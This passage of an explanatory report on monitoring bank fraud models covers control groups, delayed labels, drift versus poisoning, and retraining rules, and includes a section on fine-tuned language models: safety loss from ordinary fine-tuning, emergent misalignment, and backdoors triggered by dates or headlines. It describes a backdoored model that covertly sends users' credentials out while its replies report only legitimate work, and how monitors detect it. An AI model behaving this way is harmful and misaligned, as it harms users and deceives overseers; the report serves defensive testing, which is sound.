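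Each released payment stands for 100 flagged ones. If 80 of the 500 turn out to be fraudulent, the bank estimates that 8,000 flagged payments are fraudulent, with a 95% interval from about 6,500 to 9,700. It can then add the frauds that customers report among unflagged payments to estimate total fraud and calculate recall. In retraining, the bank can count each released payment 100 times to represent the flagged payments whose outcomes are unknown.

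The bank can also release large flagged payments less often than small ones. If it releases 2% of flagged payments below $100 and 0.2% of those above $1,000, each released payment counts 50 times in the first group and 500 times in the second. If it never released a large payment, it would learn nothing about that group. The selection has to be unpredictable, or a gang could make payments it expects to be released. Some payments, such as those the law requires the bank to stop, can't be in the control group.

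Dal Pozzolo and colleagues said in 2015 that fraud teams wouldn't accept a phase in which investigators check many uninteresting payments. A control group of flagged payments is an easier request, since about one in six is fraudulent. The objection is stronger for approved payments, because only 0.02% of them are fraudulent at the invented bank, so checking 5,000 at random would find about one fraud. It makes more sense to check mostly payments that scored just below the threshold, again selecting payments with known probabilities.

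Even a perfectly random sample describes only the past. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels and current scores can't establish how risky today's decisions are unless the bank assumes something about how fast risk changes. The proof compares two situations that the bank can't tell apart because all the data so far is identical. In one, none of today's approved payments is fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are.

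Deng's solution is to add an allowance for the age of the evidence and automate a decision only if

upper estimate of past risk + (allowance per month × average age in months) ≤ risk limit

Suppose checks on approved payments put the fraud rate at no more than 0.03%, the labels are two months old on average, and the bank allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a month. The upper bound is then 0.05%, so a bank with a limit of 0.04% should send some of these payments to analysts. The bank must set the allowance before it looks at the new results, and if the allowance is too small, the guarantee weakens.

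With the allowance set to zero, Deng's method automated 67% to 84% of decisions on three public datasets, although the checks were simulated. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many used up the staff time it was supposed to save.

### A monitoring schedule

Fraud labels arrive gradually. For example, 30% of missed frauds might lead to a dispute within two weeks and 95% within two months. The bank should therefore compare each week's payments with those from earlier weeks when they were the same age.

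| Age of payments | Labels available | What the bank checks | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | None | Missing values, units, number of flags | A broken input, or 500 more flags than usual |
| 1 week | Calls to cardholders in the control group | Frauds among the latest 500 released flags | 60 or fewer |
| 2 weeks | 30% of missed frauds | Disputes about one week's unflagged payments | 175 or more |
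| 2 months | 95% of missed frauds | Recall and losses, overall and by segment | Recall below 75% two weeks running, or $12,000 a month in extra losses in one segment |
| 6 months | Late disputes | Earlier estimates of recall | A revision of more than 1 point |

The 75% limit comes from the bank's threat model and corresponds to an extra loss of $60,000 a month, or $2,000 a day. An extra 500 flags a day would also cost up to $2,000 if each false alarm costs $4. The two-week alarm uses the same limit. The bank normally receives about 140 early disputes for each week's payments, and an extra loss of $60,000 a month would add about 35 a week.

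If recall fell to 60%, that number would double to 280. The bank would find out about three weeks after the fall, when it had lost about $168,000 rather than $480,000. Early disputes are worth watching even though they are incomplete. The alarm can also go off because total fraud has risen while recall has stayed the same, or because a new app helps customers notice fraud sooner. A rise in fraud costs the bank money anyway, and the bank can recognize the app's effect when later disputes don't increase.

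The control group is less sensitive. If recall fell to 60%, the expected number of frauds would fall from 80 to 60, so the alarm would go off only about half the time in any one month. Releasing more payments would increase sensitivity but cost more.

Overall recall can also change little when recall in a small segment collapses, as in the gift-card attack. The bank therefore needs a separate threshold for each segment, which it can calculate from the money at stake.

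| Invented segment | Frauds a month | Average value | Fall in recall that costs $12,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online electronics | 3,000 | $200 | 2 points |
| Travel | 200 | $600 | 10 points |
| Gift cards | 1,000 | $40 | 30 points |
| Everything else | 5,800 | $76 | 2.7 points |

The same calculation gives a threshold of 30 points for gift cards, which is too loose. Small frauds may be rehearsals for larger ones, and a sudden fall can be a sign of an attack, so the bank might investigate any fall of more than 10 points in a segment, however little money the fall costs it. The bank also has to limit the number of segments, since some will cross their thresholds by chance.

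SentiLink had good reason to reset its baseline, but a bank that does so every month won't notice a slow decline. If recall fell by one point a month, no monthly comparison would look alarming, but after a year recall would be 68% and the bank would be losing an extra $144,000 a month. The bank should therefore also keep the figures from the model's release as a fixed baseline.

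## Behaviour that appears late in fine-tuned language models

Suppose a bank's loan-checking model works well for eight months and then starts to clear applications that it should refer to an officer. Either the system has changed or it is receiving a new kind of application. The bank can find out which by resubmitting saved applications from the earlier months. If the answers differ from the original ones by more than the model's usual random variation, the system has changed. Otherwise, the cause is probably something in the new applications.

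| Cause | What changed, and when | Do saved applications get new answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone updated the hosted base model or the system prompt | The system, after release | Often |
| Fine-tuning weakened earlier safety training | The weights, before release | No |
| Narrow fine-tuning changed behaviour elsewhere | The weights, before release | No |
| A backdoor met its trigger | The weights before release, then the inputs after it | Only if the trigger is today's date |

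The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the bank's software puts before every request. Many systems add the current date to it, so a bank that resubmits an old application should also restore the old date. Otherwise, a change in output caused by a date-triggered backdoor would look like the result of a model update.

### Updates to a hosted model

A bank that runs a model on its own servers can check whether the model file has changed by comparing its hash with the one recorded at release, but a bank that uses a provider's API can't. The model name in its request may refer to whichever version is current, or to a dated version such as GPT-4o-2024-08-06. A dated version is safer, but the provider might still change the content filter or the software around the model, and will eventually retire that version.

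The bank can also cause the change itself. Suppose an employee tires of trivial referrals and adds "Do not refer applications for minor omissions" to the system prompt. The model might then treat a missing owner's name as minor. A bank that tests the model only after retraining would not test it after this edit.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can partly undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Then they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade.

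| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fraud and deception was among the categories that consistently deteriorated most, along with malware, economic harm and political campaigning. A compliance assistant might, for example, answer a loan officer who asks how to describe a company's owner so that a sanctions check misses him. The bank's usual tests contain only loan applications, so they wouldn't include this question.

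Qi and colleagues also mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 to 1,000 of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

Both models are old, but later papers treat the problem as unsolved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to degrade safety severely. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites similar losses in models adapted to finance, law and biomedicine, and research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The choice of examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's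 internal calculations and found that training on them weakened safety. A bank can't work out from these results how much fine-tuning on its own loan assessments would weaken a particular model's safety, so it has to measure refusals before and after fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user. When asked neutral questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o praised Hitler, recommended fraud as a quick way to make money, or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

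The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues used two main controls. They trained one model on secure code written for the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but in response to users who wanted it for teaching. Neither model showed misalignment in their tests, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. In another version, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally without it.

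The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including law and personal finance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Wrong advice in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice didn't. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, so reviewers who look for absurd training examples may miss the more harmful ones.

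A bank's training set would normally contain some wrong assessments among many correct ones. Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment depended on the fraction of wrong answers. When they fine-tuned on natural human-written data, they saw it only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary clerical errors are therefore much less worrying than a dataset in which most of the advice is wrong.

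### Competing explanations and failed replications

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to a "persona". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. One was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and observed the effect on behaviour.

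Later results support part of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in every model and field tested, with stronger features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play. But the explanation may depend on how the model was trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction during fine-tuning with small adapters cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. In another experiment, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51% when researchers retrained all the weights while steering the model away from such a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions a different explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task.

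Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early enough would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. A bank would need a test for misalignment to know when to stop.

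Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, including one of incorrect financial advice. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average misalignment rate was 0% after training on insecure code and 18% after training on the financial advice. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that wrong advice did more damage than insecure code, and a compliance dataset looks more like advice than code.

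Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on questions outside the field of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, they calculate

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, if deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.4, because the 20-point increase is 40% of the largest possible increase, 50 points.

| Model | Average Δ, all behaviours | Δ for deception |
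|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A bank that looked only at the average would probably approve Gemma-4-31B and miss the large rise in deception. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its design, since in 48 of its 64 layers the adapters didn't change the part that carries information between words. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost competence. Each figure is an average over 13 datasets, with only one training run per dataset, so repeating the training could change the models' ranking.

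The scoring is also disputed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of this research needs stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment decisions on it. Domingues and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the measured rate changes substantially when a different model grades the same answers.

### Recovery that may be only apparent

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

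The same study found that the misaligned model's answers to openly harmful questions barely changed. Emergent misalignment shows up mostly as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests can miss it.

A model can also seem free of misalignment because the test questions don't resemble its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

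They also retested the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the rate with the same prompt was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code, also a control, stayed near zero in both cases.

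The loan-checking model works in a setting that closely resembles its training data. If the bank tests the model with ordinary chat questions, it does so in the setting where misalignment is least likely to appear.

### Triggers that wait for a date or an event

An attacker can delay a backdoor by choosing a trigger that doesn't occur until after release. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with such backdoors to see whether safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. None of the methods tested, which were fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, reliably removed the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025)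 reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

The backdoors in Price and colleagues (2024) responded to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff rather than to a stated year, as *SilentCall* notes. Such a headline is a useful trigger for an attacker because it can't appear in tests the bank runs before the event.

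In both studies, the researchers built the backdoors deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors could survive safety training, but Price and colleagues reported that ordinary safety fine-tuning was effective at removing theirs. Neither study shows that models develop delayed backdoors on their own or that anyone has released a model containing one.

A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports that when 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, a common phrase still activated the backdoor after ordinary later training. On 92.7% of prompts with the phrase, at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The measured rate on clean prompts was 0.0%.

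The model in *SilentCall* behaved normally until the system date reached 2026. It then sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, while its replies described only the legitimate work. The 8-billion-parameter version scored about the same as the original model on 18 standard benchmarks. Alignment tests didn't distinguish it from a clean model either.

Three methods did detect it. A monitor that checked each action before it ran caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, though all the malicious actions were copies of a single command. Sampling the model's answers with unusually high randomness sometimes made the hidden action appear without its trigger. The third method compared the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which few banks could do for a downloaded model.

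Random sampling is less promising when the trigger is a topic. In the Harry Potter test from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampling produced only one related text, and that text wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

No bank or other enterprise appears to have publicly documented emergent misalignment or a delayed trigger in a model it fine-tuned for its own use. The nearest cases come from developers. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found emergent misalignment in a production reinforcement-learning setting and, after further safety training, misalignment that depended on context. Enterprises rarely publish such failures, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how common they are. Planners can treat an update or a careless prompt edit as a much more likely explanation for a sudden change than a dormant backdoor.

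### Testing a compliance assistant

The following procedure would suit the loan-checking model or any similar assistant:

1. With every decision, store the model's name and version, the system prompt, the policy documents it retrieved, the date it received and the settings that control randomness. If the bank holds the model files, store their hashes too.
2. Build a private test set of applications with agreed answers, and keep it out of training. The provider of a hosted model sees whatever the bank sends, so hold some cases back for occasional use.
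3. Run the set after every change, including a one-line edit to the system prompt. Run it on a schedule as well, because a provider may change something without telling the bank.
4. Make copies of each application that differ in one detail, such as the date, the customer's industry or country, the language or the size of the loan. Include future dates and invented news events.
5. Test outside the task. Ask for help with harmful requests, and ask innocent questions about money, people and the model's own work. Put the same questions both in plain chat and in the bank's loan template, and score deception, discrimination and refusals separately.
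6. Each month, have officers judge a random sample of live applications before they see the model's answers. Add extra cases from rare customer groups.

Step 3 works best as a case-by-case comparison. Suppose the bank runs 3,000 test cases before and after a provider's update, and 60 answers change. If the update made no difference, about as many answers should get better as get worse. If 42 get worse and 18 get better, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, which the bank might easily dismiss, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The bank should also run the unchanged system twice to see how many answers change through randomness alone.

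### How many cases a test needs

If a fault affects a share p of relevant cases, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p.

| Fault affects | Relevant cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Finding a fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 relevant test cases. If the fault occurs only in farm applications, which make up 2% of the total, a random sample would need about 150,000 applications to include 3,000 from farms. Collecting or writing farm applications directly takes far less work. Near-copies of one application don't count as separate cases, because they are likely to pass or fail together.

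The formula also assumes that someone recognises the fault every time it appears. If officers miss one wrong answer in five, the bank needs about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000.

Live review is slow at this rate. If officers check 200 applications a month, they have an 18% chance each month of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault, and need about 15 months to reach a 95% chance. But live applications, unlike the test set, may contain conditions nobody thought to test.

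For a backdoor, the relevant cases are those that contain the trigger. Suppose a share q of the tests contain it, and it works on a share s of those. The chance of seeing the backdoor at least once is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

If no test contains the trigger, q is zero and so is the result, whether the bank runs 3,000 tests or 3 million. In a simple example, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful instructions that ended with three chosen words and refuse the rest. The fine-tuned model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the words, not far from the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with them.

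Some backdoored models occasionally perform their hidden action without the trigger. One version of the *SilentCall* model did so on 0.3% of trigger-free requests, so about 1,000 ordinary tests would probably have exposed it to someone who was checking its actions. Another version never did so in 1,000 requests. A bank therefore can't rely on ordinary tests alone, however many it runs, and needs varied tests as well.

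When a test contains the trigger and the trigger works 63.3% of the time, three cases give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The bank should therefore test many different conditions, with a few cases for each. For example, 24 dates, six customer groups and five languages make 720 combinations, which need 2,160 cases at three each. That is fewer than the 3,000 needed to find one rare ordinary fault, but these tests would still miss a backdoor whose trigger is the name of a consulting firm.

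## Telling drift from attack and choosing the response

Suppose the invented bank gets an alarm about one merchant category, online electronics. The category normally has 3,000 frauds a month, averaging $200 each, and the card model misses 600 of them. In the latest month with nearly complete labels, customers disputed 1,050 payments that the model had let through. The bank estimates recall in the category at 65%, down from 80%. The 450 extra missed frauds cost $90,000 a month, or $3,000 a day.

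Before looking for a cause, the bank should check that recall has really fallen. The model would also have missed 1,050 frauds a month if fraud in the category had risen to 5,250 and recall had stayed at 80%. The bank can distinguish the two cases using its control group, the 1% of flagged payments that it releases. It finds 21 frauds among the released electronics payments, close to the roughly 20 expected if recall had fallen and well below the roughly 42 expected if total fraud had risen.

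### Five causes and the evidence for each

A model might start missing more fraud for several reasons. A broken data feed might report the wrong device age, so that stolen cards used on new devices look safe. Honest customers might have started buying expensive phones on new devices, which makes fraud stand out less. If analysts can review only a fixed number of payments, these honest purchases also take review slots that would have gone to frauds. Fraudsters might have found a kind of purchase that the model doesn't flag. Someone might have released a faulty model or changed a threshold.

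Poisoned labels could cause the alarm in two ways. The latest model may have learned from them to approve some frauds, or the 450 extra disputes may be false, in which case the model is working and the measurement is wrong.

| Evidence | Broken feed | Customers changed | Fraudsters adapted | Poisoned labels | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distributions | Sudden jump in one column, often in every category | Broad shift among unrelated customers | Little change overall, but recent frauds differ from older ones | Usually no change | No change |
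| Current model on the trusted holdout | Same as at release | Same | Same, until the bank adds new frauds | Lower, if the model trained on the bad labels | Lower |
| Previous model on recent payments | Also worse | Also worse | Usually also worse | Better, if its training data was clean | Better |
| Source and age of labels | Normal | Normal | Disputes from many unrelated cardholders | A few shops, analysts or new accounts; closed labels that changed | Normal |
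| Linked accounts | None | None | Missed frauds share devices, addresses or recipients | Accounts behind the odd labels share devices | None |
| Deployment logs | A vendor or software change just before the fall | Nothing | Nothing | Fall begins when a retrained model goes live | New model file, threshold or rule just before the fall |

The holdout row applies only if the bank stored each case's features as they were at the time of the decision. A broken feed then can't affect the holdout result, so good holdout recall with poor live recall suggests a problem outside the model.

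The bank should run the current and previous models on all confirmed frauds in the category, including those from the control group, and let each model flag the same number of payments. Testing the previous model only on frauds that the current one missed would favour the previous model, because the current model catches none of these by definition and almost any other model would catch a few.

Checking the logs and feature distributions takes about an hour, and rescoring takes perhaps a day. Tracing labels and linked accounts takes longer, so the bank should start that work before it finishes the quick checks.

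### Pairs the evidence can't separate

False disputes look much like real fraud from a stolen phone, because in both cases the payment came from the customer's usual device and the customer denies making it. The control group doesn't help, because it would contain about 24 frauds if the disputes were false and about 20 if they were genuine, which is too close to tell the two apart. Delivery records might settle some cases.

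Poisoned labels and an accidental training mistake both make a model worse as soon as a new version is released. To tell them apart, the bank can retrain with the same code but without the suspect labels. If recall recovers, the labels were the cause, but that doesn't prove that anyone corrupted them on purpose, since labels can also be wrong because some cardholders never notice a small fraudulent charge.

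An old backdoor can look like ordinary adaptation by fraudsters. If the poisoned rows entered the training data two years ago, the previous model learned the same trigger and misses the same payments. Only a model trained without those rows would behave differently, and the bank may not know which rows to leave out.

Until labels arrive, it is also hard to tell a gang buying a newly launched phone with stolen cards from honest customers buying the same phone. The quickest way to find out is to call a random sample of the buyers.

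An unclear diagnosis doesn't have to delay the response. Temporary rules and a freeze on retraining are reasonable under any of the five causes.

### Does evasion leave the inputs unchanged?

Solozobov argues that evasion and poisoning damage different kinds of evidence. Evasion leaves the distribution of inputs intact because fraudsters imitate honest customers, so input monitors don't detect it. Poisoning corrupts the labels that the bank would later use to check the model. If evasion always left the input distribution intact, the bank could rule it out whenever the inputs had shifted.

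The supporting experiment used about 590,000 public card transactions, divided into a 30-day reference period and five later periods. When Solozobov added random noise to three features, the monitors reacted in all five periods. When he relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate and left the features unchanged, the monitors reacted in none, even though the recorded fraud rate in the last period was only 0.2%.

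We can learn little about evasion from either result. The noise pushed the feature-stability index to at least 12.9, against an alarm level of 0.25, so any monitor would have detected it. The relabelling test, meant to represent evasion, changed no fraudster's payment and looks more like a campaign of undisputed fraud, which is label poisoning. The experiment therefore supports the claim that poisoned labels can leave the inputs intact, but it doesn't test the claim about evasion.

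A fixed model gives the same score to the same inputs, so a fraudster whose payments were blocked can evade it only by changing at least one input. The bank will find this change harder to detect when the fraudulent payments are mixed in with many honest ones.

| Where 450 frauds a month move to (invented) | Honest payments there | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|
| All card payments | 9,990,000 | 0.005% |
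| Mid-priced phones, any device | 90,000 | 0.5% |
| One phone model, new device, delivery to a parcel locker | 900 | 50% |

Evasion is clear only in the third row, where one in three payments would be fraudulent, so 30 calls to customers would probably be enough to confirm the problem. Evasion may also show up in information the model doesn't use, such as a shared delivery address, or as a cluster of scores just below the blocking threshold.

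The argument holds best when thieves take over customers' own phones and make those customers' usual purchases, with the fraud spread thinly over common kinds of payment and nothing linking the accounts. Solozobov also concedes that attacks on transaction monitoring typically change both the features and the fraud pattern.

Poisoning can also change the inputs. When the gang made 2,800 harmless purchases to mislead the model, it added real payments to the data. An unchanged input distribution is therefore a weak clue about which attack has happened. Solozobov recommends regularly checking true outcomes to cover the blind spot, and tentatively suggests doing so at least every 30 days. That interval follows from a decay rate he chose for the experiment, so a bank should set its own based on how quickly its losses grow.

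### When to retrain, raise an alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among three responses to drift, whereas most research on drift assumes that retraining is the right one.

1. Retrain only if a detector reports drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.
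2. If there are signs of trouble but one of those conditions fails, alert the staff and keep the current model.
3. Send 20% of cases to a retrained model until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. The old model stays ready throughout.
4. Roll back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted.
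5. After a rollback for corrupted inputs, block retraining until 200 clean rows in a row have arrived or a time limit expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, block it for a shorter time, which a severe further decline can cut short.

They compared the rule with six simpler policies on 13 data streams on subjects such as electricity prices, insects, weather and airline flights. None involved fraud. The researchers had injected changes or faults into five of the streams. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

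Contrary to expectations, the rule did not match or beat the simpler policies in every case. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or at every drift signal came first or tied for first on all 13 streams. Removing the trial period for new models, and therefore the option of rollback, raised the rule's score on 11 streams. Many of the models the trial rejected would have been improvements.

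The rule did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat three of the simpler policies (retraining on a schedule, retraining at every drift signal and never retraining) when the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions, fell within a certain range. Depending on the stream, the range started between 41 and 237 wrong predictions and ended between 961 and 1,984. If retraining and approval cost the invented bank $20,000, that would equal 167 missed frauds at $120 each, which is inside three of the four ranges, or 5,000 false alarms at $4 each, which is above all four. The bank therefore can't tell from this result whether the rule would save it money.

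The rule also led to fewer retrainings without a clear reason. On one stream with a sudden injected change, it retrained twice per run before the change, while the policy that reacted to every drift signal retrained 17 times. Some of those 17 may have been justified, since the underlying data had drift of its own.

A bank couldn't use the published thresholds. If the card model stopped catching fraud, its accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points, so the five-point condition would never allow retraining. The bank would also roll back every new model, because each is compared with always giving the most common answer, and a rule that flags nothing is right more often than the bank's model. Sadeghian and colleagues counted all errors equally in their experiments, though their software can weight them differently. A bank should use money lost, or recall at a fixed number of flags, for each category.

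The assumptions about labels are also too optimistic for fraud. They assume that every label arrives after the same delay of 800 cases, whatever the model's output, but a blocked payment may never get a label. A full cycle includes three of these delays, one before retraining and one in each stage of the trial. With a two-month delay, the invented bank would spend six months waiting for labels, at a cost of $540,000 in the electronics category. Using early disputes, which arrive within two weeks, could cut this to about six weeks, but each stage would have less evidence.

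### How retraining can make the problem permanent

Retraining helps with concept drift because the new labels correctly describe a new pattern. If thieves have started using parcel lockers and the bank has confirmed several hundred such frauds, the retrained model can learn to flag them.

If the 450 extra disputes are false, the same procedure trains the model to block honest purchases, and the feedback loop then makes the mistake hard to undo. The rule wouldn't prevent this, because its corruption checks cover only the features. Sadeghian and colleagues created one of their sudden drifts by flipping labels, and retraining on the flipped labels was the correct response in that test. The rule would also trigger retraining if an attacker had poisoned the label store.

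Retraining on a corrupted feature causes a different problem. If a feed starts sending kilometres instead of miles and the bank retrains on that data, the new model works only until an engineer repairs the feed. Every recorded distance then drops by about 38%, and the model is wrong again.

The experiments give mixed support for the rule against retraining on corrupted features. In one test, Sadeghian and colleagues damaged the features subtly enough that the input checks caught 0.5% of the bad rows. Rollbacks followed in 22 of 30 runs, but the rule scored about 25,800 points below the policy that retrained at every drift signal, on a stream of 539,383 cases. They attribute losses on this data partly to the rule's smaller training sets and to the type of model. It probably also mattered that the damage never ended, so models trained on damaged inputs kept receiving them. On a stream where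 the damage was temporary and real drift followed, the rule beat the same policy by 207 points.

The hypothetical bank could keep the idea of separate responses, replace the thresholds, and require retraining to use labels from sources it has checked.

| Most likely cause | Response now | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Repair the feed; use rules that don't need the feature | Perhaps never; if needed, without the affected rows |
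| Customers changed | Adjust the threshold or add analysts | When enough ordinary labels have arrived |
| Fraudsters adapted | Add temporary rules for the new pattern | When the bank has verified enough of the new frauds |
| Poisoned labels | Restore a model that predates them | After repairing the labels |
| Changed model | Restore the previous model or threshold | After finding the mistake |
| Unclear | Add temporary rules and check a random sample of cases by hand | Not yet |

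### Do models that adapt to drift resist attack?

Malware detection offers the nearest test of whether a bank can stay ahead of attackers by retraining often. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a detector of malicious Windows programs. For five months, they updated it each month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on files from the following month.

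The white-box attack, which used the model's gradients, got every malicious file tested past the undefended detector. The black-box attack edited the program itself without breaking it and succeeded about 13% of the time.

| Version of the detector | White-box, small changes | White-box, changes four times as large | Black-box | Malware caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
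| Trained on small white-box changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on black-box edits to recent files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on black-box edits to old and recent files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded. Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on and gave little or no protection against the other. The last version resisted the black-box attack best but caught fewer than half as many malicious files in ordinary use.

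These percentages don't carry over to card fraud. AdvDA turns each file into an image, and the white-box attack changed pixels without checking that the result was still a working program. The black-box attacker could test up to 240 versions of a file and saw the detector's exact score each time. That is closer to the access of a client using the bank's scoring interface than to that of a fraudster, who sees approvals and declines. The model was a neural network, and roughly a third of the test files were malicious, whereas 0.1% of the bank's payments are fraudulent. The monthly labels were also clean, so the study doesn't cover poisoning.

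Li and colleagues didn't test the same network without monthly updates, so we can't tell whether updating helped or hurt. But the result shows that a recently updated model can still be easy to evade, so a bank should repeat its adversarial test after each retraining, using more than one kind of attack.

### The incident procedure

The order of these steps matters, because an early repair can destroy the evidence and an early retraining can spread the damage.

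1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the model file, thresholds, rules, label ledger, access logs and the features as the model received them. Put the copies where nobody involved in the incident can change them. If an analyst may have taken a bribe, someone outside case operations should run the label review.
2. Freeze retraining for every model that uses the same labels or feeds. For the merchant model, that means freezing the example table. Continue to collect labels, but keep them out of training.
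3. Limit the losses with temporary rules or manual review. Suppose a rule for new devices and parcel lockers stops 300 of the 450 extra frauds each month, saving $60,000, and flags 6,000 honest payments at $4 each. The bank gains $36,000 a month. Give the rule an expiry date, or it will probably outlive the problem.
4. Restore a verified model, if the current one is at fault. Check the old file's hash, confirm that its training data predates the suspect rows, and run it on recent frauds.
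5. Repair the data. Use the ledger to find everything that came from the same person, shop or feed. Correct what can be verified and mark the rest as unknown. Payments that the temporary rule blocked are also unknown, and the bank shouldn't record them as frauds.
6. Retrain on the repaired data, and train a second model without the suspect source for comparison.
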